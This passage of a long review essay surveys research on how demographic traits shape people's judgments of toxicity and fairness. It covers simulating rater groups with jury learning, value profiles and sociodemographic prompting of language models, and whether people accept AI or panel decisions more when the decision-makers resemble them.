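Most of these studies average over many texts, which can hide a few on which groups disagree sharply. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) focused on comments that had polarised their raters and tested whether demographic traits could partly explain the division. In all but one dataset, polarised ratings of toxicity or hate speech were linked to ethnicity, particularly the ratings by African Americans. They were also consistently linked to the raters' sex. Polarisation tended to increase the further apart groups were in religiosity or in their opinions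 about toxicity. The tests don't show how much of the disagreement these links explain.

Raters differ most clearly over insults to their own group. Lerner et al. and Orlikowski et al. both cite a 2022 study by Goyal et al., which found that minority raters were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own group. LGBTQ+ raters, for example, reacted more strongly to homophobic comments. Lerner et al. also cite research in which minority raters responded more negatively to comments on subjects such as police brutality and more often reported comments as harassment.

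Averaging across a dataset can hide such differences. In a hypothetical dataset, 5% of the comments insult a group to which half the raters belong. Of that group, 70% would remove these comments, compared with 30% of the other raters. Opinion on the remaining 95% of comments is also evenly divided, but the two groups differ by only 2 percentage points. Group membership would explain 16% of the variance in ratings of the insults, but less than 1% on average across the dataset. A researcher who reported only the average might conclude that the raters' identities hardly mattered, and a developer who relied on that conclusion would make the most mistakes with the people the comments insulted.

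This supports selecting raters by trait only for some comments. Gordon and colleagues imagined panels that reserved half their seats for women or Black raters only when a post concerned them, which fits the evidence better than a panel with a fixed demographic profile. Even for those posts, having experienced the insult is a more direct qualification than belonging to the group, and a developer can ask raters about it. More sensitive raters are also not necessarily right, since they may see hostility in a clumsy joke.

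On other topics, groups barely differ. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports that political, age and gender groups ranked the persuasiveness of dialogues almost exactly as the whole sample did, so a panel matched by age or politics would have given much the same ranking as any other large panel. Agreement was lower among older raters, but only 58 raters were 70 or over. Individuals may still have disagreed with one another, because averaging over a group cancels out personal tastes.

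Matching is also unnecessary on some moral questions because most people agree about them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model correctly predicted answers withheld from it 67.3% of the time for ethical norms, but only 46.3% of the time for economic values. It tended to do best where most people in a country gave similar answers. Where opinion is divided, even a detailed profile of the user leaves a chatbot wrong about half the time.

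### Which traits predict most

No study here compares country, politics, religion, age, race and sex on the same question, and how these traits rank varies by question. Sex was among the traits most strongly linked to answers in the Moral Machine data but had no measurable effect on fairness judgments. Age made the most difference to which chatbot people preferred, but little to which arguments they found persuasive. Race did not significantly predict raters' own opinions about fair moderation but was linked to polarised ratings of toxicity.

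Country is the trait most closely tied to a person's values as a whole, judging by how easily the model in *ExpertIVS* identified it. It may still predict any single answer poorly, because many small differences can together identify a country even if each is too weak to be useful alone. There is less evidence on religion. Its effects on the Moral Machine choices were small, but those dilemmas did not cover matters that religions have rules about, such as diet or divorce.

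Political affiliation is more directly tied to values than race or sex, since people usually choose a party partly for what it stands for. But the two main American parties did not differ significantly on fair moderation, so a party label is useful only on questions the parties dispute. In the study by Lerner and colleagues, political affiliation was the only one of the three traits on the twelve-seat form that had a significant effect on raters' own fairness judgments. Age and education also had significant effects, but they were not on the form.

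## Experiments on models that judge as a chosen group

Few developers can recruit new raters for every community and every kind of comment, so researchers have tried to simulate raters. Some train a model on real people's past ratings to predict how each person would judge a new comment. Others use sociodemographic prompting, which gives a chatbot only a description of the person it should answer for.

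### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Jury learning, the 2022 system behind the twelve-seat form, predicts how real raters would score a comment. Gordon and colleagues built it like a film recommendation service, which predicts a viewer's opinion of a film from that viewer's past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Such a service usually has other viewers' ratings of the film, but a moderation tool has to judge comments that nobody has rated yet. The researchers therefore combined the recommender with a language model that compares the text of a new comment with comments the raters have already scored.

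Most raters scored only about 20 comments, so the system uses each rater's group traits to learn from similar raters. It also uses an identification number for each rater, which lets it learn where that person differs from the rest of the group.

For a new comment, the system predicts a score from 0 to 4 for every rater in the dataset. It then fills each of the twelve seats with a random draw from the raters who fit that seat's description, and averages the twelve predicted scores. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages, since any single draw might produce an unusual jury. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, the score for "slightly toxic". Whoever designed the panel can also see how many of the 100 juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

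The same predictions show how much a ruling depends on who holds the seats. The system searches for the smallest change to the panel that would reverse the verdict, measured by the sum of the squared changes in each group's number of seats. If a comment's predicted scores averaged 0.8 among conservative raters and 1.3 among liberal ones, a panel of eight conservatives and four liberals would average (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.3) / 12, or 0.97, and pass the comment. Seven conservatives and five liberals would average 1.01 and reject it. Changing one seat reverses this verdict, which outsiders would want to know if they could contest the panel.

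### What the individual adds to the group

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 comments left out of its training data and measured how far its predictions were from individual raters' scores.

| What the model used | Average error (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's group traits | 0.81 |
| The comment, the group traits and the individual rater | 0.61 |

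Group traits reduced the error by 0.09, and information about the individual reduced it by another 0.20. Traits therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and even that may overstate their effect. The dataset recorded at least seven traits for each rater, and a combination of seven is often rare enough to identify one person. In later tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, such identifying combinations were the main reason that demographics seemed to help.

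Learning about individuals also helped the raters for whom the ordinary classifier was least accurate. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.87 for White raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, narrowing the gap from 0.25 to 0.05. The full system used race as well as individual histories, so race may have contributed to the improvement. But a developer worried about an unfair classifier has a remedy other than treating Black raters as a bloc.

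Predicting a whole panel is easier than predicting one person, because some individual errors cancel out. On 550 comments that ten people had each scored, jury learning missed the average score by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that information about individuals also helps a model reproduce disagreement. On texts that divided raters, their models' predicted spread of scores was closest to the real one when the training data identified each rater. This is useful for simulated panels meant to show a split rather than a group's supposed opinion. But such a model needs past ratings from everyone it represents. It must also store their private views alongside their personal traits, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover this information.

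### The panels that moderators built

The moderators who tried the twelve-seat form mostly built panels that differed demographically from themselves. Twelve of the 18 moderators were White, yet the 16 usable panels included an average of 5.7 of the form's seven racial categories, as well as at least three genders and at least three political affiliations. These panels had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's raters. When the researchers asked why, 13 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

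These panels reversed about 14% of rulings, mostly on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose rulings changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others.

The panels are weak evidence of what people would choose for their own use. The moderators were setting rules for an imaginary public platform, while someone adjusting a private filter doesn't have to be fair to a public. They also knew that researchers would read their answers, and listing seven races on the form probably encouraged them to include them all. Still, when experienced moderators thought about governing other people, they used the form to represent a community rather than to match themselves.

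A representative panel may not win people's trust, however. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) found that participants strongly preferred panels of experts to juries of platform users, although it had predicted that they would favor juries on democratic grounds. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet the jurors strictly enough.

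### Describing a rater's values in words

An identification number helps a model predict a rater's scores, but the rater can't learn from it what the model has learned about them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to make that knowledge readable. They had a language model look at some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. They then trained another model to predict the person's remaining ratings from the description. For example, this model gave a 92% probability that a person whose profile stressed individual liberty would call refusing a vaccine moral, and a 94% probability that a person whose profile put the collective good first would call it immoral.

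To compare value profiles with demographics, the researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much each raised the probability that the model gave to a rater's actual answer. Suppose a model gives that answer a probability of 50% with no information about the rater, 60% with her value profile, and 65% with her past ratings. The profile then adds log₂(0.60/0.50), or 0.26 bits of information, and the ratings add log₂(0.65/0.50), or 0.38 bits. The profile has therefore kept about 70% of the useful information in the ratings.

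Sorensen and colleagues got similar figures from real data. In four large datasets, on political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments, the best value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information. Demographic traits generally added little, even when the model had all of them. But in the survey of political opinions, demographics did better than value profiles because political affiliation predicted so much. The model had not seen any of these raters in training, so the results apply to a new user, as long as the user first judges a few examples.

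The researchers also sorted raters into groups with similar values. For chatbot safety, two groups predicted ratings better than the raters' countries did. For hate speech, four groups did better than religiosity, the most useful demographic trait in that dataset. In the political survey, four groups did better than ideology, though they largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. The chatbot safety groups cut across almost every demographic line and differed mainly in their members' sensitivity to toxic language. A panel designer could reserve seats for people who tolerate swearing and people who don't, without asking about anyone's race or sex.

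A value profile is still a guess, since different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own, partly because some may not want an inferred account of their values to exist. Editing would also let users choose an AI's values more directly than a demographic profile does, because someone who disliked a verdict could change the sentence responsible for it but couldn't change their age.

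### Measuring how close a simulated group is to a real one

Sociodemographic prompting requires no past ratings, so it appeals to developers but also needs testing. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested it on 23 models that anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. Each model rated every text first without a profile and then with profiles that specified one or two traits, such as being Black or being a Black woman. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

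The comparison uses the full spread of a group's ratings because an average can hide too much. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. The table shows their ratings beside the probabilities from the largest Llama model when the researchers told it to answer as a man or as a woman.

| Rating | Four men | Male profile | Four women | Female profile |
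|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not offensive at all) | 0% | 12% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | 0% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 28% | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 (very offensive) | 0% | 1% | 25% | 0% |

The men and women gave the same average rating, but the men chose neighbouring points on the scale while the women split between its two ends. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the difference between two distributions of ratings with the earth mover's distance, which is based on how much probability would have to move, and over how many points, to turn one distribution into the other.

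It is easiest to calculate by comparing running totals. Over the first four points of the scale, these are 0%, 50%, 100% and 100% for the men, and 12%, 58%, 86% and 99% for the male profile. The gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the similarity is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the women. Without a profile, the model scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both profiles improved the match here. But the female profile's ratings were nearly unanimous on a comment that had divided the real women.

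Before Occhipinti and colleagues added any profile, the models were on average closest to White and college-educated raters. Models were more similar to White raters than to Black raters, by 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to continue a text, and by 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Part of this gap arose because many texts had only one Black rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When the researchers used one randomly chosen rating from each group, most of the gap for base models disappeared, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White raters than to Black raters.

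The default also varied with the task. On politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models were closest to Asian raters, and on offensiveness, most were closest to people with no education beyond high school. Men and women hardly differed. An AI without a profile is therefore not neutral, but it doesn't consistently judge like one type of person either.

### Why a "Black" profile made models less like Black raters

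Averaged over all groups, a profile made almost no difference to the 12 instruction-tuned models. Five improved, five got worse and two did not change. But the effect differed by group: profiles moved the models' judgments closer to those of White raters and men, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women.

For Black raters, the similarity fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Since the scale has four steps, a fall of 0.074 equals moving about 30% of the model's predicted probability one step in the wrong direction. The largest fall was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minorities. That conclusion fits the results for race better than those for education, where the similarity fell for people with graduate degrees and rose for those with a high school education or less.

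The wording of the prompt does not explain these losses. When the researchers rewrote the profile as an interview in which the simulated person stated the trait in the first person, the instruction-tuned models did worse for every group. Larger models matched raters better in general, but they gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

To find out what the profiles were doing, the researchers compared how far a group's average rating differed from the average of all raters with how far the profile moved the model's average rating. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and these are the results for offensiveness.

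| Group | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than other people did. With the Black profile, the instruction-tuned models' scores also rose, but by about 50% too much. This is stereotyping, because the models exaggerated a real difference between groups. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the female profile still raised the models' scores by 0.039. Asian raters scored the emails slightly lower on politeness than other people did, but the Asian profile raised the models' scores.

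The loss of 0.074 in the match with Black raters probably combines stereotyping with a general tendency to overrate offence. Moving too far does not explain the loss by itself. If a model starts exactly at the average for all raters, it is 0.052 too low for Black raters, and a shift of 0.080 improves the match by leaving it only 0.028 too high. But if the model already overrates offence compared with people and starts 0.05 above the average, it is almost exactly right for Black raters, and the same shift leaves it 0.078 too high. Even an accurate shift of 0.052 would have made this model's match worse.

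Other results in the study support this reading. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less similar they became to people's ratings, with a correlation of −0.93. The relationship was reversed for politeness, because the models had rated the emails at 0.38 on average and people had rated them at 0.58, so almost any increase brought the models closer. Yet only five of the 11 profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction that the group's ratings actually differed. A developer who checks only whether a profile brings the answers closer to a group's ratings could therefore mistake a chance correction of the model's general error for knowledge of the group.

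### What the base models did better

Base models improved, on average, for every group, including Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues could compare eleven of the instruction-tuned models with their base versions, and they suggest instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effects. This is plausible, because the human preferences that developers use in tuning might teach a model to treat the mention of a minority as a warning about offence, but the study did not test any particular stage of the tuning.

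The table suggests that the base models had learned something about how Black and White raters differ in judging offensiveness. Black raters scored the comments 0.070 higher than White raters did, and switching from a White to a Black profile raised the scores of base models by 0.075 and those of instruction-tuned models by 0.106. Black raters also gave higher politeness scores than White raters did, by 0.029, but the same switch lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

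Much of the base models' improvement also had little to do with the groups. Without a profile, the base models overestimated how offensive the comments were, and most profiles lowered their ratings. A developer would not do better by using a base model, either. Without a profile, the instruction-tuned models were already 0.077 closer to the raters than the base models were, and profiles brought the base models only 0.014 closer on average.

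### Too much identity or too little

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether profiles affect a model's answers at all. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed the answers to survey questions by less than 2% of the model's error, and not reliably in the right direction. The results for race were the weakest.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), by contrast, models including two versions of Claude greatly exaggerated how strongly identity is tied to attitudes. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among real people and as much as 67% among simulated ones. These percentages are between-group shares of variance, so they can be used directly in the earlier formula for the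 benefit of matching. A developer who relied on the simulation would expect that matching advisers to users by politics would remove more than 60% of their disagreement about gender roles, but it would actually remove about 10%.

The contradiction may come partly from how researchers phrase the task. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two phrasings. When GPT-4o mini and a Llama model answered directly as a member of a group, software usually could not tell the groups apart better than chance. When the same models predicted how a group would interpret something, the software identified the group more than 90% of the time on several topics, far more often than it could with people's answers. Lerner and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they asked human raters to guess the average American's view. Asking a model what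 Catholics think is therefore more likely to produce a caricature than asking it to react as a single Catholic.

The choice of trait matters too. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 500 invented identities and asked who was to blame in 131 everyday conflicts. Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the verdicts. Libertarian left-wing characters blamed the narrator least and authoritarian right-wing ones most, while social class made no significant difference. The researchers note that many of these patterns agree with findings in psychology, but they did not compare each type of character with real people of that type. A model that had only learned textbook generalisations would produce the same patterns.

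A model that gives the right verdict can still be wrong about the reasons for it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) asked people and five models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's moral character across the versions of the story. But a sample of 125 people saw the doctor as no keener to help others, and somewhat more hostile, when the doctor reported the fraud. All five models rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help others, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

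Demographic profiles had little effect on these ratings. A difference of nearly 16 years in the simulated person's age changed them by at most 0.22 points. Wu and Dreher had no individual demographic data for the human participants, so age may have had just as little effect on their ratings. The more serious problem is that if a simulated panel tells users why "people like them" condemned a comment, it may give reasons those people would not recognise.

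### Stronger models and explicit reasoning

Occhipinti and colleagues largely did not test the most capable current models. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they recorded each model's immediate answer, whereas leading chatbots can reason through a problem before replying. Reasoning might help a model detect its reliance on a stereotype, or it might produce a more persuasive argument for one.

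In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the most elaborate version, the model first estimated how many people in general would find a text offensive, then reasoned about whether a rater with a given background would judge it differently, and finally predicted that rater's answer.

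Adding demographic information barely improved predictions for individual raters. Accuracy, averaged over offensive and inoffensive answers, was 58.7% without it and 58.8% with it. This is unsurprising, since two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But the information did improve predictions of average opinion, reducing the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.235 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.128 for all raters together.

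The researchers attribute this to averaging, which also makes a large panel of advisers better than a single one. Part of each person's answer can't be predicted from any profile. Averaging many answers shrinks that part, which makes a small improvement in predicting the rest easier to see. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from knowing what each group thinks. If it had, we would expect the largest gain for single groups, because differences between groups tend to cancel out in the overall average, but the gain was larger for all raters together.

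A simpler explanation is that the profiles made the models' answers more varied. Without information about the raters, a model has no basis for predicting "yes" for one and "no" for another. Suppose that 30% of people find a text offensive. A model that predicts "no" for everyone underestimates that share by 0.3, which gives a squared error of 0.09. If irrelevant details in the profiles lead it to predict "yes" for a random 20% of people, the squared error falls to 0.01, even though its predictions are unrelated to who is offended.

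The models' direct estimates of public opinion show the same pattern. Without profiles, the models predicted that 37.1% of the texts would offend fewer than one person in ten, but only 16.8% did. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 25.6%. Mentioning a rater's background apparently made the models less likely to predict near-total agreement. A developer might get some of this benefit by asking for the range of opinion without naming any group.

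Reasoning helped the models identify which groups tend to take more offence than others, which giving them a profile without reasoning did not do consistently. With reasoning, some models could also recognise texts to which a group would react unusually, but they beat chance by less than four percentage points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report their main results as averages over groups, and in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues such an average hid the losses for Black raters.

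Some evidence suggests that more capable models still stereotype. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model answered as Republicans and Democrats who had read briefing material. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's simulated partisans moved in the wrong direction, while Gemini's came close to real people. On questions about their own party, Gemini's moved in the wrong direction and GPT-5.1's moved too far. A user who asked for "a Republican's view" would therefore get different distortions from the two companies' models.

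None of these experiments repeats the comparison by Occhipinti and colleagues on the most capable models of late 2026, with reasoning switched on and separate results for each group. Until someone does, a developer who offers a "Black" or "Catholic" setting would need to check it against ratings from many real Black or Catholic people, and again whenever the model changed. A developer who already had those ratings could instead train a model on those individuals' ratings, a method with a better record.

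## Whether people accept judgments more from a source like themselves

Whether a panel predicts a user's opinions well and whether it earns the user's respect are separate questions. Political scientists and legal scholars have tested whether people have more respect for decision-makers who resemble them. They showed people invented verdicts, committees and moderation panels, and varied who made the decision.

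### How researchers measure perceived legitimacy

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* measured legitimacy by having participants rate five statements from 1 to 5, for a total score between 5 and 25. The statements covered whether participants were satisfied with how a panel had handled a decision, whether the panel could be trusted, whether it could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should be the authority on such decisions.

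The last statement comes closest to measuring whether people think the decision-maker has a right to decide, while the first is close to measuring whether they like the result. People who agreed with one of the five statements tended to agree with the others (internal consistency was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum), so the total score can't fully distinguish respect for the decision-maker from satisfaction with the decision.

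The political scientist James Gibson proposed a stricter test, under which an institution is legitimate if people regard it as the proper body to decide even when they dislike its decisions. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asking 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a panel's decision before they rated the panel. This is a better measure, although less is at stake in an imagined disagreement than in a real dispute that one loses.

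Abramson treats public confidence in a verdict, its moral authority and its accuracy as three separate things. In one experiment by Bergold and Kovera, described by SPSP, 433 Black and White mock jurors saw either a strong or a weak case. Racially mixed juries discussed the evidence at a more advanced level, but they were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one.

### Mixed juries and guilty verdicts

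*Diversity and the Civil Jury* (Carbone and Plaut, 2014) reports that 67% of respondents to a survey after the O. J. Simpson trial agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than single-race juries. Ellis and Diamond tested whether people apply that belief to a particular case in *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition* (2003). Adults eligible for jury service read about a Black defendant on trial for shoplifting. The jury was either racially mixed or all of one race, and it either convicted or acquitted him.

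People rated the trial as significantly fairer if the jury was mixed, but only when it convicted. This is probably because an acquittal gives nobody a reason to suspect prejudice against the defendant. Users of an AI may similarly care little who its raters were until its judgment goes against someone.

This experiment doesn't show whether people want a balanced jury or one that resembles the defendant, because when the defendant is Black, replacing some White jurors with Black ones makes the jury both more balanced and more like the defendant. In *What Makes an Impartial Jury?*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Freitag (2023) separated the two possibilities with a sample that was half White and half Black.

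Freitag first asked participants to assemble an impartial jury. Those who knew that the defendant was Black chose more Black jurors. Participants then rated fictional trials in which the races of the jury and the defendant varied. Whatever the defendant's race, they rated juries made up mostly of one race as less fair than mixed juries, and mostly White juries as less fair than mostly Black ones. They also rated mixed juries as fairer than juries whose race Freitag did not mention. Participants apparently wanted some jurors who resembled the defendant, but not the whole jury of them that strict identity matching would produce.

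These opinions about a trial generally did not change how legitimate participants thought the courts were. People have known about courts all their lives, and one invented trial is little evidence against them. A new AI service has not built up the same goodwill, so a few rulings that look biased might harm it more.

Carbone and Plaut argue that a jury's make-up matters only to people who think group differences are relevant to the case. Someone who believes that race should make no difference may see nothing wrong with an all-White jury. A person may also care about the jury's racial make-up in a discrimination case but not in a dispute over land ownership. If this is right, a developer can't assume that a matched panel will impress everyone in the group it matches.

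### Legislators, judges and citizens

*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes a similar experiment on lawmaking. A representative sample of Americans read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing sexual harassment policies. The committee was either all male or half female, and its decision either strengthened or weakened protection for women.

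As in the shoplifting trial, the effect depended on the outcome. According to the full study, *All Male Panels?*, women's equal presence made decisions against women's interests seem more legitimate. Confidence in the process depended less on the outcome, and Clayton and colleagues report that people saw all-male institutions as less legitimate across policy areas, even when the decision expanded women's rights.

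The study also found some evidence that women's presence on the committee made the most difference to men when a decision went against women. Resemblance can't explain this, since the balanced committee had fewer men. Men may have taken the women's participation as a sign that the decision was acceptable to those it affected. If so, a panel can gain legitimacy with one group by including members of another, and a panel matched to the user would lose that benefit.

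People may accept gender balance even when a rule imposes it. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo surveyed more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies for *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*. Respondents strongly preferred gender-balanced local councils to all-male ones, even when quotas had produced the balance. *Voters prefer decisions made by panels balanced between men and women* (Piscopo, 2023) reports that British voters also see governments as less legitimate when women are absent from decisions.

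*The Legitimacy of Representation* (2017) provides better support for matching. Arnesen and Peters asked Norwegian citizens how willing they would be to accept decisions from groups that differed in who belonged to them and how they had been chosen. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves, and also from experts on the issue. They cared less about the selection procedure. People who did not get the result they wanted also accepted it more readily when the group was like them.

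Mansbridge expected this benefit from representatives who share a disadvantaged group's experience, and here it extends to ordinary citizens. But the experiment concerned groups making public decisions, and a group can include people like one citizen without excluding people like another. The experiment therefore supports giving everyone some representation at least as much as giving each person a separate panel.

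*Does Descriptive Race Representation Enhance Institutional Legitimacy?* found that having more Black judges on US federal courts made the courts more legitimate to African Americans but less legitimate to White respondents. Means and Unah (2025), in *Public Perceptions of the Fairness of Black and White Judges*, found that a judge's race consistently influenced how Black Americans rated that judge's fairness.

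White respondents' lower support is not a reason to appoint fewer Black judges. Those respondents may have been reacting out of prejudice, or objecting to the loss of a majority they had taken for granted. Perceived legitimacy includes such reactions whether or not they are justified, so a developer who only maximised it would sometimes be giving in to bigotry.

### Experts, users and algorithms as moderators

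Online moderation is closer to what AI systems do. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* used nine divisive Facebook posts, selected from 58, about hate speech, misinformation and incitement to violence. Each of 93 Facebook users saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The survey attributed one each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users.

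The researchers had assigned the decisions at random, but expert panels still scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms on the 20-point range. Agreement with the decision mattered more. Each step of agreement added 1.87 points, so moving the four steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement would add about 7.5.

Agreeing with a decision mattered about as much when experts or juries made it as when algorithms did, although a sample of 93 could have missed a modest difference. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* similarly found that agreeing with the outcome was the most consistent source of legitimacy among 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. A matched panel may therefore gain acceptance mainly by agreeing with the user more often, but the earlier calculations showed that matching on demographic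 traits usually increases agreement only slightly.

People also distinguished impartiality from trustworthiness. Just over half of participants (51%) named algorithms the most impartial decision-maker, but 34% named them the least trustworthy. An AI could therefore seem impartial but still lack the authority to decide.

Martel and colleagues asked a larger and more representative sample about nine kinds of panel that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 panels on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average ratings from participants who imagined disagreeing with the decision. Its lay panels have three members who have not passed a test and do not discuss the content.

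| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

How a panel worked affected its rating more than whether it represented the country. Choosing laypeople from a nationally representative pool rather than from the platform's users raised the rating by 0.29 points. Enlarging that panel to 30 members, requiring them to pass a test of news knowledge and letting them talk to each other raised it by another 0.77, to 4.21. A politically balanced panel with the same features reached 4.15, and both panels scored about as high as the experts in the table. Increasing the size to 3,000 did not raise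 the rating further.

Discussion made most panels seem more legitimate, but it made almost no difference for the three-person politically balanced panel, perhaps because people expected its members to quarrel.

Republicans and Democrats gave lay panels similar ratings and differed mostly in how they rated experts. Republicans rated the best lay panels above experts who discuss the content, Democrats rated those panels below the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. A company that needs both parties to accept its decisions might therefore do better with a large, qualified and mixed lay panel than with experts. Nobody rated a panel made up only of Republicans or only of Democrats, so the survey doesn't show how much a one-party panel would have pleased that party or angered the other.

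### AI that shares the user's politics

In *How do people react to political bias in generative artificial intelligence?* (2025), Messer ran three chatbot experiments with 513 participants in total. People who thought an AI's political slant matched their own were more likely to accept it and rely on it. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones, and to let it approve loans or moderate social media.

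The participants tended to take agreement as a sign that the AI was objective. This is a serious problem for identity matching, because a matched user is poorly placed to notice the AI's bias. The participants' trust also extended from their private conversations with the AI to its decisions about other people. A bank manager's agreement with the software's politics, for example, gives a loan applicant no reason to trust it.

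Lai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust*, tested whether people judge information better with a politically slanted assistant. About 2,500 participants worked with versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. People performed better, were more engaged and showed less bias with a slanted assistant than with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when they encountered views opposed to their own.

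Yet participants underrated slanted assistants and overrated neutral ones. This is consistent with Messer's result, because Messer compared slants that matched the user's with slants that did not, while Lai and colleagues compared slanted assistants with neutral ones. Together the studies suggest that people trust a like-minded AI more than an opposed one, although the opposed one may help them catch more errors.

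Lai and colleagues also gave some participants two assistants, with leanings on either side of their own. This closed the gap between how helpful the AI was and how helpful it seemed. A service could offer two such assistants instead of a single matched adviser, but users would have more to read, and some would presumably turn the second one off.

The risk of polarisation depends on who talks to which AI. Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), found that people's opinions moved towards a chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own party. This influence would push liberals and conservatives apart if each group mostly used assistants that shared its politics, but could bring them closer together if each used the other's. The experiments were short, so they don't show whether the changes would last or build up over years of use.

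### Assistants built for one community

Some services already advertise a connection with one community. Latimer, named after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer, adds material on Black history and culture to an existing language model. Magisterium AI uses official documents of the Catholic Church to answer questions and cites them.

Neither service relies on a panel of raters who resemble the user. Latimer's added material can fill gaps in a model's knowledge without showing how Black people today would judge a joke. Magisterium AI follows the Church's teaching even where many practising Catholics reject it, as on contraception. Its values come from an institution whose authority the user may accept, and have little to do with the user's demographic profile.

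That makes such a service easier to justify than a "Catholic" setting based on group averages. The user can read the cited document and knows whose authority it relies on. But this justifies the service only for people who have accepted that authority. A Catholic school that used the service to judge a Muslim pupil's essay would be imposing Catholic authority on someone who hadn't accepted it.

Users may like a community assistant for its sources, its tone or the absence of hostile answers, so its popularity is not evidence that they accept its judgments because of shared identity. A researcher could test this by showing users identical answers with and without the community label, including some answers they dislike, and asking outsiders affected by those answers to rate them too.

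### Asking a broad public

Developers have also tried to earn legitimacy by consulting many kinds of people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software grouped the participants by how they voted rather than by demographic traits. The organisers favoured proposals with support across the groups and turned them into a public constitution.

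In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's rules with one trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other might refuse to answer.

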